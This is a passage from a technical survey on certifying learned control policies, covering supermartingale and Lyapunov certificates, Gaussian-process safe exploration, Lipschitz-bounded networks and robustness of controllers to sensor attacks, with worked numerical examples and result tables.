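For an exact model, their condition reduces to γ > 1 − 1/B. In the scalar example, B is about 4.24, which again gives the bound of 0.764. Discounting can also use up the margin for model error. If the plant's true coefficient in this example is 2.3 instead of 2, the policy for γ = 0.9 shrinks the state to 72 per cent of its previous value at each step, but the policy for γ = 0.5 lets it grow by about 2 per cent per step.

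Moldenhauer and colleagues note that with a mismatch at the equilibrium, the state converges only to a neighbourhood of it. Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* that, under persistent random noise, the state keeps returning to a neighbourhood whose size depends on γ. Both results concern optimal policies. A policy from PPO or SAC is only approximately optimal, so its error in the Bellman equation would need a separate bound.

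### Forward-invariant sets for a fixed policy

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, also take the policy as given, as a regulator would when reviewing a vendor's submission. They look for a forward-invariant set that contains no unsafe states and do not try to prove convergence.

α,β-CROWN can check whether a closed loop maps a box into itself, but the invariant sets of a nonlinear loop are rarely boxes. Song and colleagues therefore train an *invertible network* T, which distorts the state space without losing information. In the new coordinates z = T(x), they fix a cube with all |z_i| ≤ 1 and train T until the loop seems to map this cube into itself. The verifier then tries to prove that

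T(f(T⁻¹(z), π(T⁻¹(z)))) lies in the cube for every z in the cube.

If the proof succeeds, the curved set T⁻¹(cube) is forward-invariant in the original coordinates. The proof only has to cover one step of the plant, which is a large advantage over a condition that covers 15 steps.

The method found a set for each of the 45 policies tested, all trained in simulation with standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Twenty of the policies controlled a pendulum, 20 a cart and pole, and 5 an aircraft that takes off vertically and moves in two dimensions. Song and colleagues also ran Yang and colleagues' joint training method with the policy kept fixed, and it found no sets.

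The sets are less useful than you would expect from the success rate. Domain experts had chosen a preferred box of states for each plant, and the aircraft's sets have only 0.016 to 0.025 per cent of the volume of its box. They are thin and slanted, so the aircraft's position, speed and tilt must match closely for the certificate to apply. A typical set fills about 0.3 per cent of the smallest box around it. All 45 sets also extend beyond the preferred box in at least one direction. The pendulum's sets span at least 0.82 radians where the experts preferred 0.6. If the preferred box were also the safety limit, none of the sets would prove that the plant stays within it.

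Song and colleagues assume a known, deterministic, discrete-time model with no disturbance. They propose enlarging the final set by a bound on how far the state can move between time steps. This covers motion between steps but not errors in the model's prediction of the next state, which could gradually move the real plant out of the set.

A disturbance would be easier to add here than to a multi-step condition, because the verifier would need extra dimensions for only one step. Training already encourages a small margin by penalising next states outside a cube of half-width 0.995, but the verifier checks only that they stay in the full cube. If it also proved that they stay in the smaller cube, the set would remain invariant under any disturbance or model error that changes each new coordinate by at most 0.005 per step.

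## Random disturbances and plants learned from data

A fixed margin such as the one in Song and colleagues' cube protects against every disturbance up to a given size, but Gaussian noise has no largest size. Suppose a closed loop takes 100 steps per second, and each step adds independent Gaussian noise w with a standard deviation of 0.1:

x⁺ = 0.5x + w.

The squares of the noise values add up to about 1 every second, so the noise eventually exceeds any finite energy limit, as exploration noise of constant variance does. It also eventually exceeds any amplitude limit, but more slowly. Its magnitude exceeds 0.5 about once every five hours and 0.6 about once every two months.

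V = x² no longer falls at every step. If E denotes the expected value over the noise,

E[V(x⁺)] = 0.25x² + 0.01.

V falls on average where |x| is above about 0.115 and rises on average closer to the equilibrium. The state eventually leaves every bounded set. It takes tens of millions of years on average to leave the set |x| < 1, so this hardly matters in practice, but no theorem can guarantee that the state stays there forever. Certificates for random noise therefore require the expected value of V to decrease, rather than V itself, and they usually bound a probability. They get a useful bound by setting a time limit, assuming bounded noise, or ending the analysis when the state reaches a target set.

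Probability also enters when an engineer estimates the plant from noisy measurements. The estimate is then uncertain, even if the plant itself is free of noise.

### A confidence band around the plant

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, study a deterministic plant x⁺ = f(x, u) = h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is a known model and g its unknown error. The algorithm learns about g by applying an action and measuring the next state. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that turns n such measurements into a prediction μ_n(x, u) of the next state and a standard deviation σ_n(x, u), which is small near the measured points and large far from them. The certificate assumes that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

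|f(x, u) − μ_n(x, u)| ≤ β_n σ_n(x, u)

for all states, actions and values of n at once. (For vectors, |·| adds up the absolute values of the entries.)

Let v be a Lyapunov function with Lipschitz constant L_v. Its value at the true next state is then at most v(μ_n) + L_v β_n σ_n. If this bound is below v(x), v decreases for every plant inside the confidence band.

A computer can check this only at finitely many states. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a grid on which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes v(x) by at most L_v τ. It changes the action by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant, and hence the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, where L_f is the plant's. The check at each grid point therefore demands an extra decrease of

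[L_v L_f(1 + L_π) + L_v] τ.

If it succeeds at every grid point in a sublevel set of v, then v falls at every state in the set.

For the system f(x, u) = x + 0.25u, the policy u = −2x halves the state at each step. With v = x² on |x| ≤ 1, the constants are L_v = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, so the margin is 8τ, or 0.08 for τ = 0.01. If the prediction is exact but the confidence band has a half-width of 0.02, the band adds 0.04, and v must fall by more than 0.12 to pass the check. Since v falls by 0.75x², the check succeeds only for |x| > 0.4. A grid ten times finer lowers this threshold to about 0.25.

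Like most branch-and-bound proofs, the check must exclude a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, so Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the starting policy already stabilises a small set around the equilibrium. Later policies must preserve this property.

### Exploring without leaving the certified set

New measurements narrow the confidence band, which can enlarge the certified set. To collect them safely, the algorithm repeats four steps:

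1. It updates the policy.
2. It finds the largest sublevel set on which the grid check succeeds.
3. Among the states and actions whose next state must land in that set, it picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for v.
4. It drives the plant there, applies the action, measures the result and updates the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action may raise v, as long as the next state stays in the set. In the example, suppose the certified set is |x| ≤ 1 and the state is 0.8. The policy would choose the action −1.6, but any action between about −7.1 and 0.72 is safe to try. An action of 0.72 moves the predicted state outwards to 0.98, which leaves just enough room for the error of 0.02, and the policy then brings the state back.

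Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every certified set lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the plant out of that region. They also show that, after finitely many measurements, an idealised version of the algorithm has found at least every safe state-action pair that an oracle would find if it were given the next value of v to within ε throughout the current safe set. This second result assumes that the algorithm can reach the states it selects for measurement.

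### The assumptions behind "with high probability"

The probability 1 − δ depends on several conditions:

- The plant is deterministic, and the state is fully observable.
- The plant and the policy are Lipschitz, with known constants.
- The measurement noise is *sub-Gaussian*, which means that large values are no more likely than under a Gaussian distribution.
- The model error g has a norm of at most B in the function space that belongs to the Gaussian process's *kernel*. The kernel specifies how closely the errors at two points are related, and a small norm means that g varies smoothly.

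Under these conditions, one can use

β_n = B + 4s√(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the size of the measurement noise and γ_n measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. With B = 1, s = 0.1, γ_n = 10 and δ = 0.01, β_n is about 2.58. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises it only to 2.69. But if the true norm is 3, β_n should have been 4.58, and the stated probability no longer holds. The measurements can't confirm B, because g could have a sharp bump between two measured states. The engineer has to justify B from knowledge of the plant, much like Donti and colleagues' bound on the error of a linear model.

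The probability also applies to the whole data set, not to a single run. If the band does not contain the true plant, the certificate may fail on every run from the same initial state.

### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The prior model used too small a mass and ignored friction, so the first policy applied too little torque and had a small certified region. The algorithm then trained a policy with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and the pendulum never fell during training. After 50 measurements, the certified region was much larger and lay inside the true region of attraction.

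Berkenkamp and colleagues considered the theorem's β_n too conservative and set it to 2 in the experiment. This gives high confidence at each state separately but not at all states together. A Gaussian prediction has about a 95 per cent chance of being within two standard deviations of the truth. For 100 independent predictions, the chance that all of them are is about 1 per cent. Predictions at neighbouring states are far from independent, so the true chance is higher, but unknown. The run shows that the method can work, but it does not have the theorem's joint guarantee.

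In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) apply confidence intervals to whole predicted trajectories. The controller plans several steps ahead and requires the plan to end in a known safe set, which ensures that a safe action still exists at the next step. They test the controller on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole.

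Neither the band nor the grid margin in Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof covers wind that acts on the plant during operation. More data would narrow the band around the average next state, but the wind would still make the actual next state vary around that average.

### Functions that do not rise on average

For noise of this kind, suppose that V is non-negative and that E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) at every state with V(x) < λ. Start a run at x₀ and stop it as soon as V reaches λ or more. Since V never rises on average, its expected value in the stopped run is at most V(x₀) at any time t. Let q be the probability that V has reached λ by then. Those runs contribute at least λq to the expected value, and the others contribute at least zero. Therefore λq ≤ V(x₀), and since t was arbitrary,

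P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

The values of V in the stopped run form a *supermartingale*, a random sequence whose next value is, on average, no larger than its current one.

For example, suppose the state halves with probability 0.8 and doubles with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of the past. With V = |x|, the expected next value is 0.8|x|, so a run that starts at |x| = 1 has a probability of at most 1/8 of ever reaching 8. With V = x², the expected next value is exactly x², and the bound becomes 1/64. This is the true probability, so the choice of V can greatly affect how tight the bound is.

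#### Reaching a target with probability one

In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) train a neural network V whose value falls by at least ε per step, on average, from every state outside a target set. From a starting state x₀, the system then reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. If V(x₀) = 5 and ε = 0.1, the average is at most 50 steps, and the chance of needing 500 or more is at most 10 per cent.

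They also give a bound that shrinks exponentially with time. They state it in terms of the largest change in the state per step, but the inequality they rely on requires the largest change in V. As printed, multiplying V by a large constant would improve the bound without changing the plant.

Stability also requires that no possible noise value can drive the state out of the target set. For x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ 0.1, the set |x| ≤ 0.2 qualifies. No bounded set qualifies under Gaussian noise, so the experiments use triangular noise, whose density falls linearly to zero at a maximum value. Once the state is in the target set, the guarantee that it stays there is deterministic and holds even if an adversary picks the noise within that range.

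The verifier uses a grid with the same Lipschitz margin as Berkenkamp and colleagues. It bounds the expected value of V by dividing the range of the noise into cells, bounding V on each cell and weighting each bound by the cell's probability. In one experiment, Lechner and colleagues trained a pendulum policy with two layers of 128 ReLU neurons, using PPO and a penalty on steepness. They then found a certificate for the fixed policy in 176 seconds. It covers starting states where the absolute values of the angle and speed add up to at most 0.5, and a target where they add up to at most 0.2. The theorem assumes that the noise can't carry the state out of the larger region, which the decrease of V alone does not prove.

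#### Reaching a target before an unsafe set

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) adds an unsafe set. V must be at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), V must fall by at least ε on average in the next step. By the bound above, there is then a probability of at least p that the state reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set.

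They first trained each policy with PPO and then searched for a certificate. The table shows the highest probability they could certify.

| Task | 100 PPO iterations, then policy and V trained together | 20 PPO iterations, then only V trained | 20 PPO iterations, then policy and V trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two states | 93.3% | None | 96.7% |
| Pendulum | 92.1% | None | None |
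| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | None | 80.9% |

The middle column shows the results for policies that must stay fixed, and the search failed on all three tasks. These policies had little training, so the failures may be due to the policies themselves. For the linear system, the weaker starting policy led to the higher certified probability, which suggests that the figures depend on the search as well as the policy.

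A certified probability of 92.1 per cent allows failure in up to 7.9 per cent of runs, so the chance of at least one failure in ten independent runs could be as high as 56 per cent. The guarantee ends when the state reaches the target, unless the target set has the closure property that Lechner and colleagues require.

### Later supermartingale certificates

High probabilities make V hard to represent. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least a million at the unsafe ones. Its logarithm only has to rise from 0 to about 13.8. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on Žikelić and colleagues' certificates by using this logarithmic form.

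*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) works with stochastic differential equations, which describe noise in continuous time. Neural certificates already existed for such equations, but on systems with two states, the paper's verifier needed significantly fewer cells than an earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues. The new method also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems, including a noisy version of the chaotic Lorenz system, and certified a probability of 95 per cent for each. In simulations, every run reached its target safely.

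Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, obtain the certificate from a value function, as Long and colleagues do for plants without noise. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in a target set and 0 elsewhere, and let J be its expected discounted reward. Outside the target, the Bellman equation is J(x) = γE[J(x⁺)], so J rises on average as long as the policy can reach the target. The function

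W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − J(x)

is non-negative and falls on average. Discounting, which made Long and colleagues' cost-based value function rise, here produces the decrease.

If the policy needs at most H steps on average to reach the target, Abate and colleagues guarantee a decrease of at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, while J can be as large as 100. Errors in a learned value function could easily hide such a small decrease. In their experiments, they avoid this problem by solving the Bellman equation directly on a finite grid world. Their theory also covers continuous states and more complex tasks, such as visiting a region repeatedly.

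### "Lyapunov" functions for an expected cost

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) use the word "Lyapunov" for a different guarantee. Each state has a *constraint cost* d(x), such as 1 for a collision, and the expected total over a run must not exceed a limit d₀. Their function L is non-negative, is zero when the run ends, and satisfies

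d(x) + E[L(x⁺)] ≤ L(x), with L(x₀) ≤ d₀.

Adding up the inequality along a run shows that the expected total cost is at most L(x₀), and hence at most d₀.

The method starts from a policy that already satisfies the limit and spreads the unused allowance over the run. Suppose this policy has an expected cost of 1, the limit is 5, and a run lasts 100 steps on average. L(x) can then be the expected remaining cost plus 0.04 for each expected remaining step. A new policy is acceptable if it satisfies the inequality with this L at every state. At each state the inequality is linear in the action probabilities, so the policy update is a linear program.

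Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, where an agent must reach a destination and sometimes moves in a random direction. With a known model, their safe policy iteration kept the expected number of obstacle visits within the limit at every obstacle density they tried. Their deep-learning versions also stayed within the limit once they had found a safe policy, but they estimate L from data, so the proof does not apply to them exactly.

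The inequality does not imply stability. An agent that stays in an obstacle-free corner until time runs out has no constraint cost but never reaches its destination. The inequality also does not guarantee that each run is safe. A limit of 5 collisions per run on average allows a policy that hits 50 obstacles in one run out of ten and none in the others.

One can choose the cost so that the limit applies to a probability. Chow and colleagues add a state variable that records whether the agent has already entered a hazardous region, and assign a cost of 1 only to the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of entering the region before the run ends, so a limit of 0.01 allows entry in at most 1 per cent of runs. A supermartingale gives the same kind of guarantee, and both guarantees depend on the probabilities in the model.

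### Random noise and an adversary

Suppose an adversary decides whether the state halves or doubles in the earlier example. It can double the state three times and reach 8 with certainty, although the certificate gave a probability of at most 1.6 per cent. Limiting the size of the disturbance wouldn't stop the adversary, because it uses only values that the noise can also produce. Forcing it to double in exactly 20 per cent of the steps wouldn't help either, because it could still double in the first three. The proof assumes that each step is random given all earlier steps, and an adversary that plans ahead violates this assumption.

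A certificate can tolerate some error in the noise distribution. With V = |x|, the expected next value is at most |x| if the probability of doubling is at most one third. The bound of one in eight then holds even if an adversary chooses a new probability within that limit at each step. The tighter bound from V = x² requires a probability of at most 0.2. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) concerns models whose transition probabilities depend on parameters. Covering an adversary with full control of the noise requires replacing the expected value with the largest possible value of V(x⁺), which gives the deterministic condition again. No such certificate exists in this example, because the state can double at every step.

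*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking such certificates while the system runs. Over a long run, observed values of V can reveal a wrong noise model, but an adversary may need only a few steps. In the example, a monitor would have to warn after two doublings to prevent a third from coming first. Two doublings at the start occur by chance in 4 per cent of runs, so a monitor with a lower false-alarm rate can't reliably warn in time.

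## Adversarial errors in what the policy observes

An attacker can also leave the plant alone and falsify the sensor reading. The policy then reacts to a state the plant is not in, and the plant's own motor supplies the harmful force. The scalar example becomes

x' = −x + π(x + δ), with |π(z)| ≤ k|z| and k < 1,

where δ is the error in the reading. As the first section showed, this error does no more harm than a push of size k|δ| on the plant, and a push that never exceeds |d| leaves the state within |d|/(1 − k) in the long run. The long-run bound for a sensor error is therefore k|δ|/(1 − k). For |δ| ≤ 0.2 it is 0.2 at k = 0.5 and 1.8 at k = 0.9. The policy π(z) = kz reaches the bound under a constant error, so no smaller one holds for the whole sector. A larger k does damage twice, because it turns the same error into a stronger push and leaves less damping to resist it.

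If the sector bound is verified only for |z| ≤ 1, both the state and the reading must stay in that range. A state of size k|δ|/(1 − k) can produce a reading of size |δ|/(1 − k), so a proof that starts from rest needs |δ| ≤ 1 − k. The steep-edged policy from the first section, with k = 0.5, shows that this limit can be exact. A constant error of 0.49 moves the state to 0.49, where it stays, but an error of 0.51 makes the state diverge.

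On an unstable plant, a policy can also be too gentle. Take x' = x + u with u = −K(x + δ) and K > 1. The long-run bound is now K|δ|/(K − 1), which is 11|δ| for K = 1.1, 2|δ| for K = 2, and close to |δ| for very large K. (Delays and limited motors stop an engineer from raising K indefinitely.)

### Comparing an attacked run with a clean one

A sector bound is enough for these results because they measure the state from the equilibrium. But a vehicle that follows a road or flies through wind is rarely at an equilibrium, so it is more useful to know how far an attack moves it from where it would otherwise have gone, and a sector bound is not enough to determine that.

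Suppose a constant push of 1 acts on the scalar plant. Let π(z) be −0.5z for z between 0 and 0.9, 0.5z for z above 1.1, and a straight line in between, with π(−z) = −π(z). This policy satisfies the sector bound with k = 0.5, but its slope reaches 5. From rest, the state settles at 2/3. If an attacker then adds 0.3 to the reading for one second, the state rises past 0.99, keeps rising after the attack ends, and settles at 2. An error with an energy of only 0.09 has shifted the state permanently, but the sector bound still holds because it allows a push of 1 to move the state as far as 2.

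A slope bound rules this out. Let the policy's slope lie between −L and L, with L < 1, and let e be the difference between the attacked and the clean run. The push is the same in both runs, so it cancels, and

e' = −e + [π(x + e + δ) − π(x)],

where the bracket is at most L(|e| + |δ|) in size. The difference therefore ends up within L|δ|/(1 − L), whatever push the two runs share. With L = 0.5, an error of 0.3 can move the state by at most 0.3, and the shift fades once the attack stops.

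Control theorists call a property *incremental* if it compares two runs of the same loop. A loop is *contracting* if runs with the same inputs converge to each other exponentially. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) points out that bounding the model error separately along each run leaves a constant offset between the runs. A Lipschitz bound on the difference between the two errors removes the offset, because that difference vanishes as the runs approach each other.

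### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The designer of a *Lipschitz-bounded network* fixes an upper limit L on its Lipschitz constant, and the network respects this limit whatever weights training produces. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, compared four ways to build one:

- *Spectral normalisation*, the baseline, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. Takase and colleagues limited their policies in a similar way.
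- *Almost orthogonal layers* (AOL) rescale the columns of each matrix, and training tends to bring its singular values close to 1.
- *Cayley layers* use exactly orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.
- *Sandwich layers* build on an IQC description of the activation functions, with an adjustable weight for each neuron. A single matrix may have a norm above 1, as long as the network as a whole respects the limit.

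Spectral normalisation gives a valid but often loose bound on a network's Lipschitz constant. For example, the diagonal matrices with entries (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) both have norm 1, so the product of their norms is 1, but applying one after the other shrinks every vector to a tenth of its length. A network built from such layers is much smoother than the bound requires, and it may be too smooth to perform its task.

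### Pendulum and Pong under attack

Barbara and colleagues' first task was to swing up a pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton metre. The best policy switches abruptly between full torque in opposite directions, so a small measurement error can reverse the motor. They trained ordinary networks and Sandwich networks with PPO, using ten random seeds for each setting.

Limiting L to 4 barely lowered the reward under normal conditions, to −157 from the ordinary network's −153. When the reading arrived 0.1 seconds late, or an attack of size 0.11 falsified it, the ordinary network could no longer hold the pendulum upright. The Sandwich network still could, with small oscillations under attack. The bound explains much of this, because an error of 0.11 can change the Sandwich policy's torque by at most 0.44 newton metres, whereas a full reversal is a change of 2 newton metres.

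With L = 3, performance fell even without an attack. Barbara and colleagues say this is because the optimal policy is not smooth, so a very tight limit may exclude every good policy.

The second task was the video game Pong, in which the policy sees only images and a perfect result is a 21–0 win. The table shows the average score without perturbation and the smallest perturbation that made the policy lose. Each figure is an average over four trained networks and 20 games.

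| Network | Limit L | Score | Random noise | Attack, Euclidean size | Attack, largest change to a pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 19.5 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 10 | −19.4 | – | – | – |
| Spectral normalisation | 60 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 0.21 |
| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 0.49 |
| Cayley | 10 | 17.8 | 28.7 | 154 | 1.59 |
| Sandwich | 5 | 17.5 | 33.4 | 183 | 2.01 |
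| Sandwich | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | Over 200 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 43.3 | 0.63 |

The Sandwich network with L = 10 had a normal score 0.6 points lower and withstood attacks more than ten times as large in Euclidean norm. Lowering L to 5 reduced both the score and the robustness, although Barbara and colleagues note that these networks may not have finished training.

The networks with spectral normalisation show that robustness depends on more than smoothness. At L = 60, the steepest slope that a search found was about 25, compared with 738 for the ordinary network. Yet the normalised network lost under smaller perturbations than the ordinary one did, probably because it won only narrowly without them.

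These results are empirical, so a stronger attack might beat the same networks with a smaller perturbation. The Lipschitz bound L limits how much a perturbation can change the network's output, but it does not guarantee a score. In Pong, the network rates each possible move, and the top-rated move cannot change if its lead over every other move exceeds √2 L times the size of the perturbation.

### The condition on the plant

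A policy that always outputs zero has a Lipschitz constant of zero, and no sensor attack can change its output, but it lets an inverted pendulum fall. A Lipschitz bound on the policy therefore cannot certify the closed loop without a condition on the plant.

The simplest is the incremental small-gain condition, which Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, derive as a special case of a result for incremental IQCs. Let g be the plant's incremental L2 gain, the largest ratio of output difference to input difference between two runs, each measured by the square root of its energy. If

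gL < 1,

the closed loop is contracting, and a sensor error δ changes the plant's output by at most gL/(1 − gL) times the size of δ. For the scalar plant g is 1, which again gives L/(1 − L).

This condition, like Takase and colleagues' small-gain test, does not work for an upright pendulum, so it certifies none of the swing-up policies, not even the successful one with L = 4.

Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, use a condition that can vary from state to state. Their policy receives the observation h(x) and acts on a plant x' = f(x) + B(x)u. If B is constant, two neighbouring runs drift apart or together according to the matrix

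A_cl = ∂f/∂x + B J_π J_h,

where J_π and J_h hold the slopes of the policy and of the observation map. The loop is contracting if there is a positive definite matrix M(x), called a *contraction metric*, with

A_clᵀM + MA_cl + M' + αM ≤ 0 at every state, for some α > 0,

where M' is the rate at which M changes along the run. The policy's slope appears only in combination with the plant's, so a slope that is safe on one plant can be dangerous on another.

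In this model, a bounded disturbance acts on the plant and the observation is exact. But the same inequality also covers a falsified observation h(x) + δ. The error changes the action by at most L|δ|. If B has norm at most b and the eigenvalues of M lie between m₁ and m₂, the attacked run ends up within

(2bL/α) √(m₂/m₁) |δ|

of the clean one. For the scalar plant, M = 1 and α = 2(1 − L) give the earlier bound.

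Zinage and colleagues train M as a second network alongside a PPO policy and test the result on a four-legged robot. In a handstand test, the robot stayed within a circle around its starting point under their policy but left the circle under three baselines with the same reward. The training loss penalises violations of the contraction condition only at sampled states, so the proof also relies on bounds derived from the networks' Lipschitz constants.

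### Incremental gains for deep networks

The small-gain condition is quick to use because it reduces a network to a single number, but it discards everything about how the network and plant interact. A semidefinite program with a constraint for every neuron keeps that information, but its size grows with the number of neurons. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) develops an intermediate method.

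They bound the incremental L2 gain of the whole loop. If two runs have disturbances d and d', and outputs e and e', a gain of g means that

Σ|e − e'|² ≤ g² Σ|d − d'|² + a term that vanishes when both runs start from the same state.

With d' = 0, this limits how far an attack can move the output from the clean run. Yin and colleagues' certificate measures all signals from an equilibrium, which a network's biases can shift or remove. Working with pairs of runs also avoids this problem.

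The activation functions have slopes between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input differs by Δv between two runs and its output differs by Δw, then Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0. The full program adds up these constraints, weighting each neuron's constraint by its own multiplier. Wang and colleagues split the program's large matrix inequality into one part for the plant and one for the network. The two parts share matrices that describe how much the network's output can change in response to differences in each direction of its input. An ordinary Lipschitz constant is the special case in which all directions count equally.

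The algorithm works through the network one layer at a time, using existing fast methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. The remaining matrix inequality depends only on the plant and the widths of the last two layers. If it has no solution, the algorithm adjusts the shared matrices and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

They tested the method on two synthetic plants, with 50 neurons per layer, and on a spacecraft docking problem. The table gives the smallest gain each method certified on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

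| Loop | Full program | New method | Small-gain condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, 20 layers | 6.48 | 6.51 | 7.40 |
| One state, 100 layers | Out of memory | 6.49 | 7.35 |
| One state, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 6.92 | 7.61 |
| Five states, 20 layers | 7.76 | 7.91 | 9.82 |
| Five states, 100 layers | Out of memory | 7.98 | 9.72 |
| Five states, 5,000 layers | Out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
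| Spacecraft docking | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The new method thus keeps most of the full program's accuracy at a depth where the full program no longer fits in memory. At 5,000 layers, the most accurate Lipschitz estimator also ran out of memory, so the rows for that depth use a less accurate one.

In the docking example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a linear controller, and the strength of each thruster may be wrong by 5 per cent. The gain of 1.23 means that if two runs start from the same state and the difference between their thrust disturbances has energy 1, the difference between their states has energy at most 1.23², or about 1.5. This bound assumes the same thruster error in both runs, so it does not cover an attacker who weakens a thruster in only one.

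Wang and colleagues' equations can model a sensor attack as a disturbance to the network's input. In all three experiments, however, the network receives the exact state, and the disturbance acts on the plant and in some cases on the measured output. The published gains therefore don't cover falsified readings, although the same program could compute a gain for them.

As in Gu and colleagues' method, the rest of the loop must be stable without the network. Incremental convergence also does not guarantee that the plant comes to rest. Wang and colleagues give a time-varying counterexample in which all runs approach each other but none settles at a fixed point. If any run does settle, the others settle at the same point.

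### A budget for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the reward instead of the state, and they need no model of the plant. Their adversary adds an error ε_t to the observation at each step, subject to a budget for the whole episode:

√(Σ|ε_t|²) ≤ B.

The adversary is *adaptive*, meaning it can decide when and how to use its budget based on everything that has happened so far. In Pong, for example, it can reserve its budget for moments when the ball is close to the paddle.

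The defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. Suppose this noisy policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is about 91 per cent if B = σ and 63 per cent if B = 2σ.

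The proof shows that, in the worst environment, no adaptive adversary can do more harm than one that uses its whole budget B to change a single number in the first observation. The problem then reduces to distinguishing two Gaussian distributions with means B apart. Kumar and colleagues construct an environment and a policy that attain the bound, so improving it requires an assumption about the task.

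The engineer estimates p by running the noisy policy many times. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and a confidence level of 95 per cent. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeed, the engineer can conclude at that level only that p is at least 0.9997, so the guaranteed success rate drops to one half at a budget of about 3.4σ.

The method was tested on the games Pong and Freeway, a cart with a pole, and a car that must climb a hill. On Pong and the cart, the smoothed policy's certified reward under any attack within the budget was higher than an undefended policy's reward under an actual attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later obtained tighter bounds for larger budgets, most clearly on Freeway, though the advantage shrinks as σ increases.

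#### How the budget compares with finite energy

Kumar and colleagues' adversary can add sensor error with total energy at most B², and a Lyapunov proof can use this limit. In the scalar loop with k = 0.5, the error δ acts like a disturbance d of size at most ½|δ|, so the first section's inequality V' ≤ d² becomes V' ≤ ¼δ². If the system starts at rest, an attack with energy B² therefore never moves the state further than B/2, and the energy of the state never exceeds B².

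Both guarantees hold against an adversary who plans ahead, but they weaken as an attack continues. A constant error of 0.2 uses a budget of 2 after 100 steps and 20 after 10,000. To keep B/σ at 1 for 100 steps, the smoothing noise needs a standard deviation of 2, ten times the error it protects against. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates do not scale with the length of the game, so they mainly used a version of Pong that ends after one goal, typically after about 100 steps.

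In other respects the guarantees differ:

- *What they protect.* Smoothing bounds an average reward or a probability of success over a finite episode. The state may still go anywhere that the reward does not penalise. A Lyapunov proof bounds the state on every run.
- *What they assume.* Smoothing works for any policy and environment, including image inputs and policies that react abruptly, but its guarantee applies only to the environment and starting states from which the test episodes came. A Lyapunov proof needs equations for the plant and covers every starting state in the certified set.
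- *What the adversary may know.* Kumar and colleagues' adversary can see all past noise but must choose its error before it sees the noise for the current step. A Lyapunov bound does not depend on any secret.

In a stable plant, the effect of an early error decays, and a Lyapunov proof uses this decay. If an attacker uses half the error budget at the start and then waits, the state will have nearly returned to equilibrium before the attacker uses the rest. The smoothing bound does not account for this recovery because it does not depend on the plant's dynamics.

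Smoothing also conflicts with the stability certificates in earlier sections. It adds Gaussian noise to the sensor readings, so a proof that assumes amplitude-bounded errors no longer applies.

### Stability proofs that include sensor errors

Most recent stability proofs for learned policies place the disturbance in the plant. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* does this too, although it also limits the policy's steepness. *React to Surprises* comes closer to a proof against observation attacks, because its plant model includes an unknown error v in every measurement as well as a disturbance w on the state.

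The design starts from an *observer*, which uses a model to predict the next measurement, and a controller that already stabilises the plant. The learned network receives only the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, and adds its output to the existing controller's action. Control theorists call this arrangement a *Youla parameterisation*.

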